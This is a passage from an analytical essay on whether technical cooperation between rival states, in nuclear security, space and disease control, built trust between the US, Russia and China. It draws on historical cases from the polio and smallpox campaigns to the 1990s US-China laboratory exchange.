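A month later Putin, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their declaration contained no timetable and no commitment to reduce arsenals, according to Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Shortly before the summit, the three governments were reportedly also discussing limits on AI in nuclear arsenals (The Moscow Times, *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use*, 2026). Russia said in 2023 that it would continue to honour a separate 1988 agreement on missile-launch warnings. All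 these contacts are talks or messages, and none brings engineers together to secure weapons or materials.

### Pride, rivalry or leverage?

The simplest explanation is that Russia recovered, stopped needing help and would no longer accept unequal terms. This fits the events of 2010 to 2013 well, when Russia left the programmes that most resembled aid and signed a research agreement in which each side paid its own costs. It also explains why Russia still wanted to work with the United States in third countries, where both would be helping someone else.

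Resentment of unequal terms explains the 2014 break much less well. Russia had accepted the new terms for Rosatom only 18 months earlier, and much of the work was due to continue until 2018. Russia had not become richer in the meantime either. The rouble fell to a record low on 16 December 2014, the day officials signed the document ending the work. Resentment also cannot explain why Russia suspended the research agreement in 2016, since that agreement treated the two countries as equals.

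Wider rivalry better explains the breaks in 2014 and 2022, both of which followed a Russian attack on Ukraine. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, told PRI (2015) that it was "no longer politically sustainable" in Russia to admit needing American help. His remark involves wounded pride as well as rivalry. Accepting help had been embarrassing for years, but the crisis made it politically dangerous. American politicians faced similar pressure, and members of Congress began proposing bans on funding the cooperation before Russia ended it.

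Rivalry was also growing before Crimea. Putin returned to the presidency in 2012 convinced that Washington had encouraged the protests against him, and that autumn he expelled the US Agency for International Development. The rivalry may have hardened Russia's position on the umbrella agreement. But if rivalry alone had driven the decision, Russia would have had little reason to negotiate a replacement.

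Leverage helps explain which projects each government stopped. In 2014 the United States cut the scientific and energy cooperation that Russia valued and kept the security work that it valued itself. Russia then cut the security work. Two years later Putin attached demands to the plutonium agreement, which Reuters (2016) read as a sign that he was willing to use nuclear disarmament as a bargaining chip. But the demands were so large that he probably did not expect Washington to meet them, so they look more like retaliation than serious bargaining. The United States kept its sanctions, and Russia eventually left the agreement.

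Together, these explanations fit the dates better than any one of them alone. Unequal terms made Russia want to reduce the cooperation, rivalry made it politically damaging to keep what remained, and the wish to retaliate influenced what each side cut. None of them depends on the specialists losing trust in each other. During the freeze, 55 American and Russian experts proposed more than 50 new joint nuclear projects, according to NTI's *Joint report highlights need and opportunities for U.S. and Russian cooperation*. Their governments did not accept the invitation to rebuild the relationship.

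The contrast with Kosovo suggests that personal ties might have mattered. The 2013 agreement had removed Russia's Defence Ministry from the cooperation, so when Russia annexed Crimea, nobody had direct contact like Moon's with General Frolov. But Russia also needed the money more in 1999, and nobody knows whether a phone call would have made a difference in 2014.

### Why the space station survived

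Cooperation on the International Space Station went through the same crises, and it is the usual example of US–Russian cooperation that politics cannot break. *Applying Lessons of US-Russian Space Cooperation to Revive Nuclear Security Partnership*, published by Russia Matters, a Harvard project, attributes the success partly to equal status and tangible benefits. When Simon Saradzhyan and William Tobey wrote it, American astronauts could reach the station only in Russian Soyuz capsules. Russia earned billions of dollars from building parts of the station and launching American satellites and astronauts. NASA avoided the cost of keeping its space shuttles in service, which it estimated at more than $2 billion a year.

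The American company SpaceX began carrying astronauts to the International Space Station in 2020, so the United States no longer needed Soyuz. The partnership might have ended after the invasion of Ukraine if transport had been its only basis, but in July 2022 the two space agencies agreed to carry each other's crew members without payment. They still depended on each other to run the station. Engines on the Russian side help keep it in orbit, and American solar panels provide much of its power.

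This dependence also made threats to leave less convincing. A Russian deputy prime minister said in 2014 that Russia would not stay beyond 2020, and the head of its space agency said in 2022 that it would leave after 2024. In 2023 Russia agreed to stay until 2028.

Space cooperation fared worse where the two countries could manage without each other. Russia stopped supplying rocket engines to the United States in March 2022. NASA and Roscosmos are not building a joint successor to the International Space Station, and Russia plans to work with China on a Moon base. If trust had sustained the partnership, both countries would probably show more interest in continuing it after the station retires. Crews and flight controllers need to trust each other to work safely, but mutual dependence better explains why their governments let them continue.

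The station also did little visible good for the wider relationship. Crews have lived there continuously since 2000, through Russia's war with Georgia in 2008 and both attacks on Ukraine. Relations might have been even worse without it, but there is no clear sign that working together in orbit changed how either government saw the other's intentions.

Nuclear security work could hardly create this kind of dependence, because Russia could pay its own guards and build its own fences, and no government would willingly make a rival indispensable to the protection of its warheads. Trade in reactor fuel comes closer to creating it. Russia's sales of uranium from dismantled weapons lasted their full 20 years, until 2013. American power companies kept buying other Russian enriched uranium after the 2022 invasion, and when Congress banned the imports in 2024, it allowed waivers until 2028 because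 replacements were scarce.

### Which results outlasted the cooperation

Defenders of threat reduction can reply that critics who point to the collapse after 2014 are judging the programme by whether it built lasting trust, which it did not need to do. A dismantled submarine stays dismantled even if relations between the two countries worsen.

The argument is strongest for the uranium that Russia diluted into reactor fuel, about 500 tonnes by 2013. Power stations have since used most of it, and no thief or future government can turn it back into bombs. Russia cannot recover the missiles and silos that were destroyed either, but it can build new ones and has done so. Destroying old weapons removed some that might have caused an accident or an unauthorised launch, but it could not limit the size of the future arsenal, which New START was meant to do.

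The removal of nuclear weapons from Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine in the 1990s prevented three new nuclear states from emerging. This result proved partly reversible in 2023, when Putin announced that Russia had begun moving nuclear weapons back into Belarus, though under Russian control. Ukraine still has none, but it gave them up in return for promises to respect its borders. Russia broke those promises, and many Ukrainians now regret the exchange. They might reasonably dispute that everyone gained from the removal.

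Fences, cameras and vaults lose their value more gradually. Bunn writes in the Belfer Center's *Rebuilding U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation* that the partners completed substantial upgrades for warhead sites and naval fuel before the 2013 cut-off, but never did much of the planned training, testing and maintenance. In 2006, staff at several Russian sites had told American officials that they might not be able to maintain the equipment without US support, and Roth reports that some of it fell into disrepair. When the United States withdrew money from particular sites, the Russian government did not increase its own spending there. In February 2015, the US Energy Department said that Russia would fund the work the department had planned, but that promise does not show that the equipment still works.

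Theft by insiders is even harder to prevent, because an employee with a pass can get past a good fence. In 2010 Russia dismissed the commander of a warhead storage site, who was reportedly accused of stealing American money meant for security, among other things. Preventing insider theft requires honest managers, accurate records and staff who believe that a colleague might steal. When Roth was writing, Russian rules did not require sites to run analyses that would detect someone stealing small amounts of material over a long period. Joint work could help change these practices, but only if it continued for years.

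The two countries also lost the chance to learn from each other. In the 1990s Russian experts found a fault in American accounting software that could make nuclear material disappear from the records, and correcting it helped both countries. American officials also lost much of their ability to see how well Russia protects its material. They now have to rely mostly on intelligence and Russian assurances to judge whether Russia has kept its equipment in good repair and its guards well trained.

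A government that expects political relations to worsen should therefore do irreversible work first, such as diluting uranium or removing it from vulnerable sites. If a project will need upkeep, the partners should train local staff and secure a domestic budget while they still have access. The Americans and Russians set up a programme for this only in the early 2000s, about a decade after the first security upgrades.

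## Did joint work against disease change how rivals saw each other?

Work against disease is a fairer test of functionalism than nuclear security because the public can see the benefit, as Mitrany's theory requires. In the 1950s, parents in both Moscow and Cincinnati dreaded polio, which could paralyse a child within days.

### Testing a polio vaccine on Soviet children

By 1956 American children were receiving Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, an injection of killed virus. Albert Sabin, a virologist in Cincinnati, had made an oral vaccine from weakened live virus. He needed to test it on millions of children who had not received Salk's, and such children were becoming hard to find in the United States. The Soviet Union had growing epidemics and no vaccine of its own.

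Early that year a Soviet delegation that included the virologists Mikhail Chumakov and Anatoli Smorodintsev came to study American methods. Both governments quietly approved the visit, according to Scientific American, but the visitors had to cross the country by train instead of flying, and the Americans were sure that at least one of the "doctors" worked for the KGB. Chumakov and Sabin got on well though they shared little language. Sabin went to Moscow in June, after two FBI interrogations that Distillations, a history of science magazine, calls gruelling. He then asked the State Department for permission to send virus samples.

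Security officials in both countries had doubts. Vargha, in *Polio Vaccination across the Iron Curtain*, found that the FBI and the State Department approved the exchange despite Defense Department warnings about how the materials and research could be used. Hotez (2017), in *Russian–United States vaccine science diplomacy*, reports that the health minister in Moscow obstructed the large trials and that Chumakov went over his head to the Kremlin. According to TheArticle's *The vaccine and the Iron Curtain*, Anastas Mikoyan, a member of the Soviet leadership, overruled the secret police. As with Velikhov and Gorbachev thirty years later, a scientist with access to the top Soviet leadership could get a quick decision.

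The trials began with 10 million children and eventually reached 100 million people under 20, according to Hotez's earlier *Vaccine Diplomacy*, though other accounts put the second figure at 77 million. Many American scientists did not believe the Soviet results until the World Health Organization (WHO) sent a Yale virologist, Dorothy Horstmann, to check them in 1959 and she found that the trials were sound. In August 1960 the US surgeon general approved Sabin's strains for manufacture, less than four months after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and a summit in Paris collapsed over it.

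The polio work therefore achieved the first three of the four outcomes: the partners completed the task, Sabin and Chumakov trusted each other, and the cooperation survived a political shock. There is no sign of the fourth, strategic trust. East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961 with Soviet backing, and the Cuban missile crisis followed a year later. Hotez, who advocates vaccine diplomacy, credits joint US–Russian work since the 1950s with improving foreign relations as well as science, but all his examples are vaccines and health programmes. The American government did accept Soviet data that affected the safety of American children, but it did so after an independent check, and Moscow had little reason to lie because Soviet doctors were giving the same vaccine to Soviet children.

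### Smallpox eradication

In May 1958, Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed a larger project, a worldwide campaign to eradicate smallpox, and promised 25 million doses of vaccine a year. He was in Minneapolis with the first Soviet delegation to attend the WHO's annual assembly since the country walked out of the organization ten years earlier. The Soviet Union had stopped the disease from spreading at home by 1936, but travellers from countries such as Iran and Afghanistan still brought in hundreds of cases a year.

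The United States gave the smallpox plan little support. Manela explains in *A Pox on Your Narrative* that Washington was already paying for a WHO campaign against malaria, in which the Soviet Union had no role, and saw the smallpox plan as a Soviet attempt to take the lead. For several years the smallpox programme had one medical officer in Geneva, four field staff and at most $200,000 a year.

American policy shifted towards fighting smallpox in 1965. The malaria campaign was failing because mosquitoes were becoming resistant to the insecticide DDT, and American epidemiologists had come to think that smallpox was a better target. It spread only between people, almost everyone who caught it had visible symptoms, and a good vaccine existed. President Lyndon Johnson also wanted a cheap and uncontroversial way to show goodwill, because the Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation in poorer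 countries. At home, officials defended such health programmes as a way to stop communism from spreading among the sick and poor, so rivalry with the Soviet Union was one reason the United States worked with it.

The intensified campaign began in 1967, when smallpox was still killing about two million people a year, and the last natural case occurred in 1977. The Soviet Union gave nearly 1.7 billion of the roughly two billion doses of vaccine, sending most of its doses directly to the countries that needed them. The campaign's international cost was $98 million. About a third came from the budgets of the WHO and other international bodies, to which the United States was the largest donor. The United States also gave $25 million directly and lent the campaign its director, Donald Henderson of the Communicable Disease Center (CDC), now the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

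Moscow had wanted a Soviet director and objected to Henderson at first. When Henderson asked Dmitry Venediktov, the head of the Soviet delegation, to continue the vaccine donations, Venediktov told him that the Soviets had "checked you out" and found him honest. Some Soviet vaccine was of poor quality, and Henderson settled such problems privately so that his partners would not lose face. In one case, according to the obituary *Donald Ainslie (D. A.) Henderson, MD, MPH (1928–2016) Smallpox Eradication*, Zhdanov had dinner at the Hendersons' home and then invited Henderson to Moscow to talk about vaccine quality and recruiting staff.

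Henderson later recalled only one failure in the partnership. The staff had adopted a phrase from a novel by the Soviet dissident Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn as a slogan for the last stage of the campaign, and the Soviet co-author of the final report insisted on leaving it out. Manela suspects that Henderson, who was keen to present a Cold War success, made the relationship sound smoother than it was. The archives show a more fragile relationship. Even so, the two sides worked together through the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia, the Vietnam War and civil wars in several countries where vaccinators were working.

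Manela attributes the cooperation partly to political neglect. Leaders in Moscow and Washington took little interest in the campaign after approving it, which left people such as Henderson and Venediktov free to solve problems themselves. The WHO also gave the superpowers a neutral place to work and could take the credit that neither would have given the other. These arrangements protected the work but also made it less likely to affect foreign policy, because the people who ran foreign policy were hardly involved and neither government had to tell its citizens that the rival had done something good.

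An international commission certified the eradication of smallpox on 9 December 1979. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan before the end of the month.

### The secret Soviet weapons programme

During these years the Soviet Union was also secretly developing smallpox as a weapon. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which bans developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It then expanded its programme, much of it under Biopreparat, which passed for a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969.

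Most of the Soviet doctors and vaccinators who fought smallpox probably knew nothing about the weapons research, but Zhdanov, who had proposed eradicating the disease in 1958, did. According to the memoirs of Igor Domaradsky, his deputy on the council, Zhdanov chaired a scientific council in the 1970s that helped direct the research, which could have brought smallpox back. His proposal may still have been sincere. The Soviet Union wanted to eradicate the disease, but some of its leaders also wanted smallpox as a weapon, which would become more dangerous as vaccination stopped and immunity faded.

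Henderson was right to trust his Soviet colleagues to deliver vaccine and improve it. An American official who took their conduct as evidence about Soviet military policy would have made a serious mistake, because a government that meant to break the Biological Weapons Convention had almost as much reason to donate vaccine as one that meant to comply.

Contact between experts helped to hide the Soviet biological weapons programme for a time. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. In 1988 Soviet doctors and officials presented this explanation to scientists in the United States, and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and a leading campaigner against biological weapons, found it plausible. The presentation misled American scientists because the Soviet side chose what to show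 them. Meselson was later able to correct the error because President Boris Yeltsin's government let him lead a team to Sverdlovsk to investigate. The team mapped where the victims had been and showed in 1994 that these places lay in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory.

Western governments learned about the Soviet biological weapons programme mainly from defectors, beginning with a Biopreparat institute director who reached Britain in 1989. Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. That September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit each other's biological sites, but the visits stopped within a few years, largely because Russia would not open its military laboratories.

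The United States and Russia still hold the only official stocks of smallpox virus. The American stock is at the CDC in Atlanta. Russia moved its stock in 1994 from the Moscow institute that had tested samples for the eradication campaign to Vector, a Siberian laboratory that had belonged to the Soviet weapons programme. For decades, the WHO's members have discussed destroying the virus, and both governments have resisted. They say they need it for research on vaccines and drugs, but keeping it is also a hedge in case someone else has it.

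### Pentagon money in Soviet laboratories

After 1991 the United States extended threat reduction to the remains of the Soviet biological programme. The International Science and Technology Center paid for some of the civilian research at Vector. Kazakhstan let American contractors dismantle a huge Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk built to produce anthrax. Russia's military laboratories stayed closed to outsiders, so conversion in Russia was incomplete, and outsiders could not tell how much remained to be done.

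The programme later shifted more of its effort to public health laboratories in other former Soviet republics, which had inherited collections of dangerous microbes, often poorly secured. The United States paid for safer buildings, staff training and equipment to detect outbreaks. In Ukraine, the work took place under a 2005 agreement between the US Defense Department and the Ukrainian health ministry. The Pentagon spent about $200 million there on 46 laboratories, clinics and diagnostic sites, all of which Ukraine owned and ran, according to The Deep Dive's *What Gabbard Called Never-Before-Seen Intelligence Was a Decades-Old Pentagon Program*.

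Russia had been complaining about such laboratories for years. In 2018 its Defence Ministry accused the United States of running a secret weapons programme at the Lugar Center, a public health laboratory in Tbilisi, Georgia. The Pentagon denied it. That November, Georgia invited foreign specialists to inspect the building. Russia declined to take part, and the specialists who did reported nothing that looked out of place in a civilian laboratory.

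Zanders (2023) writes in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation* that the claims about Ukraine also began as a low-level campaign. The campaign was already a decade old when Russia escalated it after invading in February 2022. Russia said documents from Ukrainian laboratories showed military research, and it took the matter to the UN Security Council three times by mid-May. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine.

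Russia then called a formal meeting to discuss a suspected violation, as any BWC member can. Only Cuba had done so before, in 1997. At the meeting, in September 2022, Russia raised an American patent, the microbes in Ukrainian collections, a Turkish drone that it said could spray aerosols, and the American funding. The United States and Ukraine answered each point.

Lentzos, in *Biological weapon allegations*, sorted the reactions of the 90 countries that attended the BWC Formal Consultative Meeting (2022). Only Russia said that the United States and Ukraine had violated the treaty. Besides the two accused, 42 countries rejected the charges. Eight, including China, said that Russia had raised questions that deserved an answer, 12 supported the treaty without taking sides, and 25 put no view on record. The meeting's official report recorded no consensus on the outcome, which was almost inevitable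 because Russia and the countries it accused all had to agree.

In October Russia asked the Security Council to set up a commission of its 15 members to investigate the charge, the first such request under the treaty. The commission would have had about four weeks. On 2 November Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the ten elected members abstained. Lentzos reads the abstentions mainly as a defence of the treaty and its procedures, since most of those countries had said they saw no evidence. But a UN official had told the Council that the UN lacked both the mandate and the technical capacity to investigate. International bodies had found no evidence for the charge, but they had not carried out an inquiry that might have convinced doubters it was false.

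### How protection came to look like a threat

The simplest explanation for the accusations is that Russia wanted to justify a war. The timing and Russia's refusal to join the visit in Tbilisi both support this. But it doesn't explain why the accusations were so easy to make.

A laboratory that can identify anthrax has to keep some anthrax, so its inventory looks much the same whether its purpose is medical or military. The money for the laboratories came from the Pentagon agency that had paid to destroy missiles in Russia, because Congress had put the whole threat-reduction programme in the defence budget. Russian officers also knew that the Soviet Union had hidden weapons research in apparently civilian institutes, and some of them may have sincerely suspected the Americans of doing the same.

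Russia's role had also changed. It had been the partner in the nuclear work, and its officials could see what the Americans were doing at Russian sites. The laboratory work was done with Georgia and Ukraine, which had quarrelled with Moscow and wanted to join NATO, and Russia could only watch from outside. The laboratories may have built trust between Washington and Kyiv, but they also gave Russia a new reason, or at least a new excuse, to distrust both.

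In 2026 the suspicion also came from within the US government. On 12 June the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced evidence that the United States had funded more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries, including Ukraine, and said that powerful people had covered this up. Her office's press release, *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program* (2026), alleged secrecy and dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which can make a microbe more infectious or harmful. It did not say that the laboratories were making weapons. Russia's Defence Ministry nevertheless said a week later that the declassified US documents supported its charges of military work in Ukraine, according to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026).

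The evidence was thin. The Pandora Report (2026), a biodefence newsletter from George Mason University, described it as four slides, none from a finished intelligence assessment and two copied from a Russian briefing. The Ukrainian programme was not secret, since the Pentagon had published a fact sheet on it in March 2022. Fox News reported that one of the declassified documents, about a veterinary laboratory in Kharkiv, had warned that the site could become a target of Russian propaganda. Ukraine again denied the charges.

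Biological threat reduction thus had some success with the first outcome, especially outside Russia, and made the fourth less likely. That does not prove it was a mistake, because unlocked collections of plague and anthrax were dangerous and Russia would probably have found another pretext for its invasion.

### The United States and China after SARS

China's cooperation with the United States on disease grew out of its mishandling of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), which appeared in southern China in late 2002. Officials hid the extent of the outbreak for months. SARS killed nearly 800 people worldwide. Afterwards the Chinese government rebuilt its disease surveillance and accepted much foreign help. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) expanded its Beijing office, worked with Chinese laboratories on influenza, and placed an American epidemiologist in China's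 disease control agency to help train field investigators.

The benefits of China's partnership with the United States seemed clear in 2013, when a new bird flu, H7N9, began infecting people in eastern China. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequences on the day China announced the first cases, and the CDC had a sample of the virus within two weeks. The partnership had helped build the laboratories that made this possible. Chinese leaders also wanted to act quickly to avoid repeating the embarrassment of SARS.

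Sharing became harder before the American presence had shrunk much. In August 2018, during the trade war, the New York Times reported that China had been withholding newer H7N9 samples from the United States for more than a year.

The deepest cuts came soon afterwards. According to PolitiFact, the CDC's staff in China fell from 47 people (eight Americans and 39 Chinese) in March 2019 to 14 (three of them American) by December. A Reuters investigation, published in The Business Standard as *US slashed CDC staff inside China prior to coronavirus outbreak*, gives nearly the same totals but measures the decline from January 2017, with most of it in the last two years. The National Science Foundation and the US Agency for International Development closed their Beijing offices in the same period, according to PoliticusUSA's summary of the Reuters report, *The United States Slashed the CDC's Staff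 in China Before Coronavirus Outbreak* (2020).

Linda Quick, the epidemiologist inside the Chinese agency, left in July 2019 after learning that her post would end in September, according to KFF Health News' *Trump Administration Eliminated CDC Position Intended To Detect Disease Outbreaks In China* (2020). A few months later, a new coronavirus began to spread in Wuhan.

### Did the old ties help in January 2020?

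Personal contacts did carry some information. On 3 January 2020 the CDC's director, Robert Redfield, heard about the outbreak by phone from his Chinese counterpart, George Gao. On 11 January Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, let Edward Holmes, a colleague in Australia, post the first public copy of the virus's genome online. The authorities closed Zhang's laboratory the next day for what they called rectification.

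The contacts achieved much less where the Chinese government wanted control. Several Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus more than a week before Zhang's release, but the national health authorities had told them not to publish. On 6 January the United States offered to send CDC experts, but China admitted none until mid-February, when two Americans joined a WHO mission. China did not publicly confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January.

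Joe Biden's presidential campaign argued that the missing CDC staff would have given the United States a critical early warning. The CDC denied that Quick's departure had made it learn of the outbreak later. Quick might have heard something from the field investigators she helped to train, and a few days' notice would have been valuable. But Gao reportedly learned of the outbreak on 30 December from messages circulating online, because local officials had not used the reporting system that China built after SARS. An American in his agency would probably not have known much sooner. A larger office in Beijing could have helped Washington interpret what it heard in January, but it probably could not have made Wuhan's officials report their cases.

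Gao's phone call to Redfield resembles General Frolov's calls with Moon during the Kosovo war. But Frolov's directorate controlled much of the work they discussed, while Gao ran a technical agency that could not announce an epidemic or let foreigners in.

Within weeks the two governments were blaming each other. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman suggested in March that the US Army might have brought the virus to Wuhan, and President Trump called it the "Chinese virus". Joint research became part of the quarrel. The US National Institutes of Health had funded bat coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology through an American non-profit. People who suspected that the virus had escaped from that laboratory saw the grant as a sign of American complicity. The Trump administration cancelled the grant in April 2020. A WHO advisory group said in June 2025 that it still could not settle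 the virus's origin, partly because China had not supplied the data it requested.

The political conditions for rebuilding the relationship have worsened. In May 2025 Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other countries of concern. The United States left the WHO in January 2026, so the two governments no longer both belong to the institution that Manela considers indispensable to the smallpox campaign. In June the New York Times reported on a plan to reduce the CDC's work on diseases abroad.

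The post-SARS partnership achieved much of its purpose, as China's laboratories and epidemiologists became much more capable. It also built trust among the participants, as Gao's call suggests. But it did not survive the trade war and the pandemic, and neither government came to trust the other more on security matters.

### Why disease differs from nuclear security

Joint vaccine work met Mitrany's conditions about as well as any project between rivals could. The work on polio and smallpox visibly benefited hundreds of millions of people, most of them outside the two superpowers. Political trust still did not follow, so secrecy cannot be the main reason nuclear work had such small political effects. Mitrany might reply that the public never came to depend on a joint agency, because each country ran its own vaccinations and claimed much of the credit. That is a reasonable defence, but rivals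 are unlikely to set up such an agency.

Smallpox eradication was easier to start and to protect because its benefits were widely shared, and no country wanted to be the one that blocked it. The benefits also lasted, since the end of smallpox did not depend on anyone maintaining security fences in a hostile country.

Biological weapons are much harder to check for than nuclear ones. An inspector can count missile silos and weigh plutonium, but a few microbes can grow into a large stock, and a vaccine factory uses much of the same equipment as a weapons factory. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no inspectors. Its members spent years negotiating a system of declarations and visits, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. China and Russia can now demand such a system whenever they accuse the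 United States over biological weapons, as they did in a joint statement three weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

Where inspections can do little, a government needs more confidence in its rival to take the same risk, and an innocent government has more trouble clearing its name. The partners in Georgia and Ukraine might have made accusations less plausible by funding the laboratories through a civilian health agency and employing scientists from neutral countries from the start. Russia could still have made its claims, but it could not have quoted Defense Department contracts.

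## What did technical cooperation between Washington and Beijing leave behind?

The United States and China never ran a joint nuclear programme on the scale of Cooperative Threat Reduction. In the 1990s their weapons laboratories ran a small exchange that at its peak funded the equivalent of two full-time scientists at each of three American laboratories. Each country covered its own costs, so China had no American money to gain or lose. The exchange collapsed in 1999, and later cooperation was mostly training, workshops and talks.

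### Physicists make the first contacts

The first contacts grew out of the scientific exchanges that had resumed in the 1970s. In the early 1980s Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen. Yang Fujia, a Shanghai physicist with close ties to the weapons programme, arranged the trip. According to Hecker's *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), Agnew walked through the test tunnels and took rock samples home for Los Alamos to analyse. His hosts asked for American help with permissive action links, the code locks that Kennedy's officials had described to Moscow. The Energy Department refused, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it.

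In June 1990, a year after the Tiananmen killings, China let five more Americans visit Lop Nur and several weapons institutes. Hecker writes that the Chinese knew that only two of the five were full weapons scientists. The other three worked in foreign intelligence analysis. Both countries' weapons scientists therefore understood from early on that their guests would report what they saw.

Hecker led a Los Alamos group to China in October 1994. Yang had advised him to come as a scientist if he wanted to work with the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), which designs China's nuclear weapons, and to take any official business separately to the military commission above it. The academy's staff talked openly about Tiananmen and about wanting a few more nuclear tests before a ban took effect, but they did not mention that the academy was carrying out a test at Lop Nur that week.

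Hecker hoped for something like the Russian programme, which had started with basic science and moved towards warhead safety. The Energy Department's leaders supported him, but most of Washington worried about Chinese espionage and about China's possible links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. The State Department limited the work to protecting nuclear material and to methods for arms control and nonproliferation. An interagency group had to approve every subject. Hecker complained that the laboratories lost the close ties they had built with Chinese weapons scientists because of these controls.

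### Four years of workshops

In *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998), Nancy Prindle, who managed the China projects at Sandia, described the work while it was under way. The two sides had made trust an explicit aim and agreed to look for technical ways to build it by sharing information about how they ran their nuclear facilities. Workshops to choose joint projects began in fiscal year 1996.

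One of the more successful workshops, in Beijing in August 1997, covered how American weapons scientists help their government control nuclear exports. Eighteen CAEP scientists travelled 28 hours from Mianyang, in Sichuan, to attend. China issued new rules on nuclear exports the same week, so the workshop cannot have caused them, but it gave the scientists a reason to seek a role in applying them. "The government has to listen to us", one CAEP representative said. That ambition fits Peter Haas's account of how experts influence policy.

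The Americans had less success with a proposal to record the tremors from mine blasts in both countries, which would have helped analysts distinguish such blasts from nuclear tests. CAEP said the work was outside its remit. The Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology, which had run China's tests, feared that the data might let outsiders calculate the power of past explosions. Soviet and American specialists had solved a similar problem in 1988 by filtering a signal, but the Chinese institute's superiors had not yet given it permission to work with Americans at all.

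The main project was a demonstration in July 1998 at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian institute outside Beijing. In a vault-like room containing real nuclear material, the partners showed Chinese officials how instruments, alarms and accounting software could work together to prevent theft. The Chinese provided the measuring equipment, and the Americans the sensors and software. The partners also published a guide in Chinese and English. In June 1998, about two years after the workshops had begun, CAEP's reviewers still had a shared glossary under review.

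Late in 1998 a joint committee planned to install one of the techniques at a working fuel factory. Politics stopped the programme before the installation, so four years of work produced a good demonstration but did not secure an operating site. By comparison, the American and Russian laboratories had secured a building full of bomb-grade uranium in Moscow in less than a year.

### The Cox Report and its critics

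In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its missiles. That October it added the nuclear laboratories to its inquiry. In 1995 a Chinese agent had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with details of several American warheads, including the W-88, which arms Trident submarine missiles.

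The committee finished its classified report in January 1999 and released a public version in May. The committee accused China of stealing design information on every thermonuclear warhead then deployed on American ballistic missiles. It also said visits and conferences gave China chances to target American weapons scientists outside official meetings. According to the Arms Control Association, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman replied that China had never stolen nuclear secrets from any country.

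The most detailed rebuttal came from Stanford, where Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999), in *The Cox Committee Report*, found factual errors and unsupported conclusions in the committee's work. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist, pointed out that the committee had not traced any particular loss to the open exchanges. According to Marco Di Capua, who handled Chinese affairs at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, counterintelligence staff checked the backgrounds of Chinese visitors, and briefed American travellers before each trip and questioned them afterwards. American delegations brought their own interpreters and spoke only English, even if some members knew Chinese. Di Capua wrote that the discussions never came close to science that could help China's weapons programme.

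American intelligence agencies had meanwhile made their own assessment, which a panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed. The agencies concluded that Chinese spies had obtained classified information, including at least basic design information on several modern warheads, and that this had probably sped up China's development of future weapons. They thought China was more likely to have used the information to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. But they could not say how much China had learned from spying, meetings with foreign scientists, publications or its own research, so they neither blamed nor cleared the exchanges. The Carnegie Endowment (1999) complained that the political uproar had drowned out their findings.

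Most of the people making these arguments had a stake in them. Republicans in Congress wanted to blame the losses on Clinton's policy of engaging China. Di Capua's laboratory had helped run the exchange, Panofsky had worked with Chinese physicists for years, and Hecker had proposed the programme. The Jeremiah panel's finding is the most useful because it satisfied neither camp.

Hecker's 2026 account also weakens the laboratories' defence, though he did not intend it to. He argues that China was more interested in how American laboratories worked than in what American warheads looked like. Chinese visitors wanted to know how the laboratories attracted good scientists and tested computer models against experiments, and CAEP later rebuilt itself along similar lines. Precautions to protect secret documents would have done little to stop this learning. However, Hecker attributes much of it to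 earlier visits, American universities, open publications and scientists returning to China. A small programme on locks and accounting probably added little, and ending it did not stop CAEP from catching up.

### A dispute over two adjectives

Each side remembers the other ending the exchange. Yao Yunzhu, a retired major general in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), writes that the United States halted it in 1998. Di Capua's dates suggest instead that the break came in February 1999, when two Chinese institutes postponed joint activities and China's chief arms control diplomat, Sha Zukang, cancelled a visit to Sandia. They did so largely because of American politics. Sha told his hosts that a Chinese official's visit to an American weapons laboratory would only inflame passions further, and American agencies and members of Congress were also discouraging contact.

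The atmosphere at Los Alamos was hostile by then. Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American scientist, spent months in solitary confinement as a suspected spy but was never charged with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him.

In January 2004 Hu Side, CAEP's former head, told Hecker that he wanted to resume the work. General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw China's nuclear weapons research, asked for an American letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the US nuclear weapons complex, could persuade the Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "beneficial". The Obama administration would not put both statements in writing either, and direct cooperation between the weapons laboratories never resumed.

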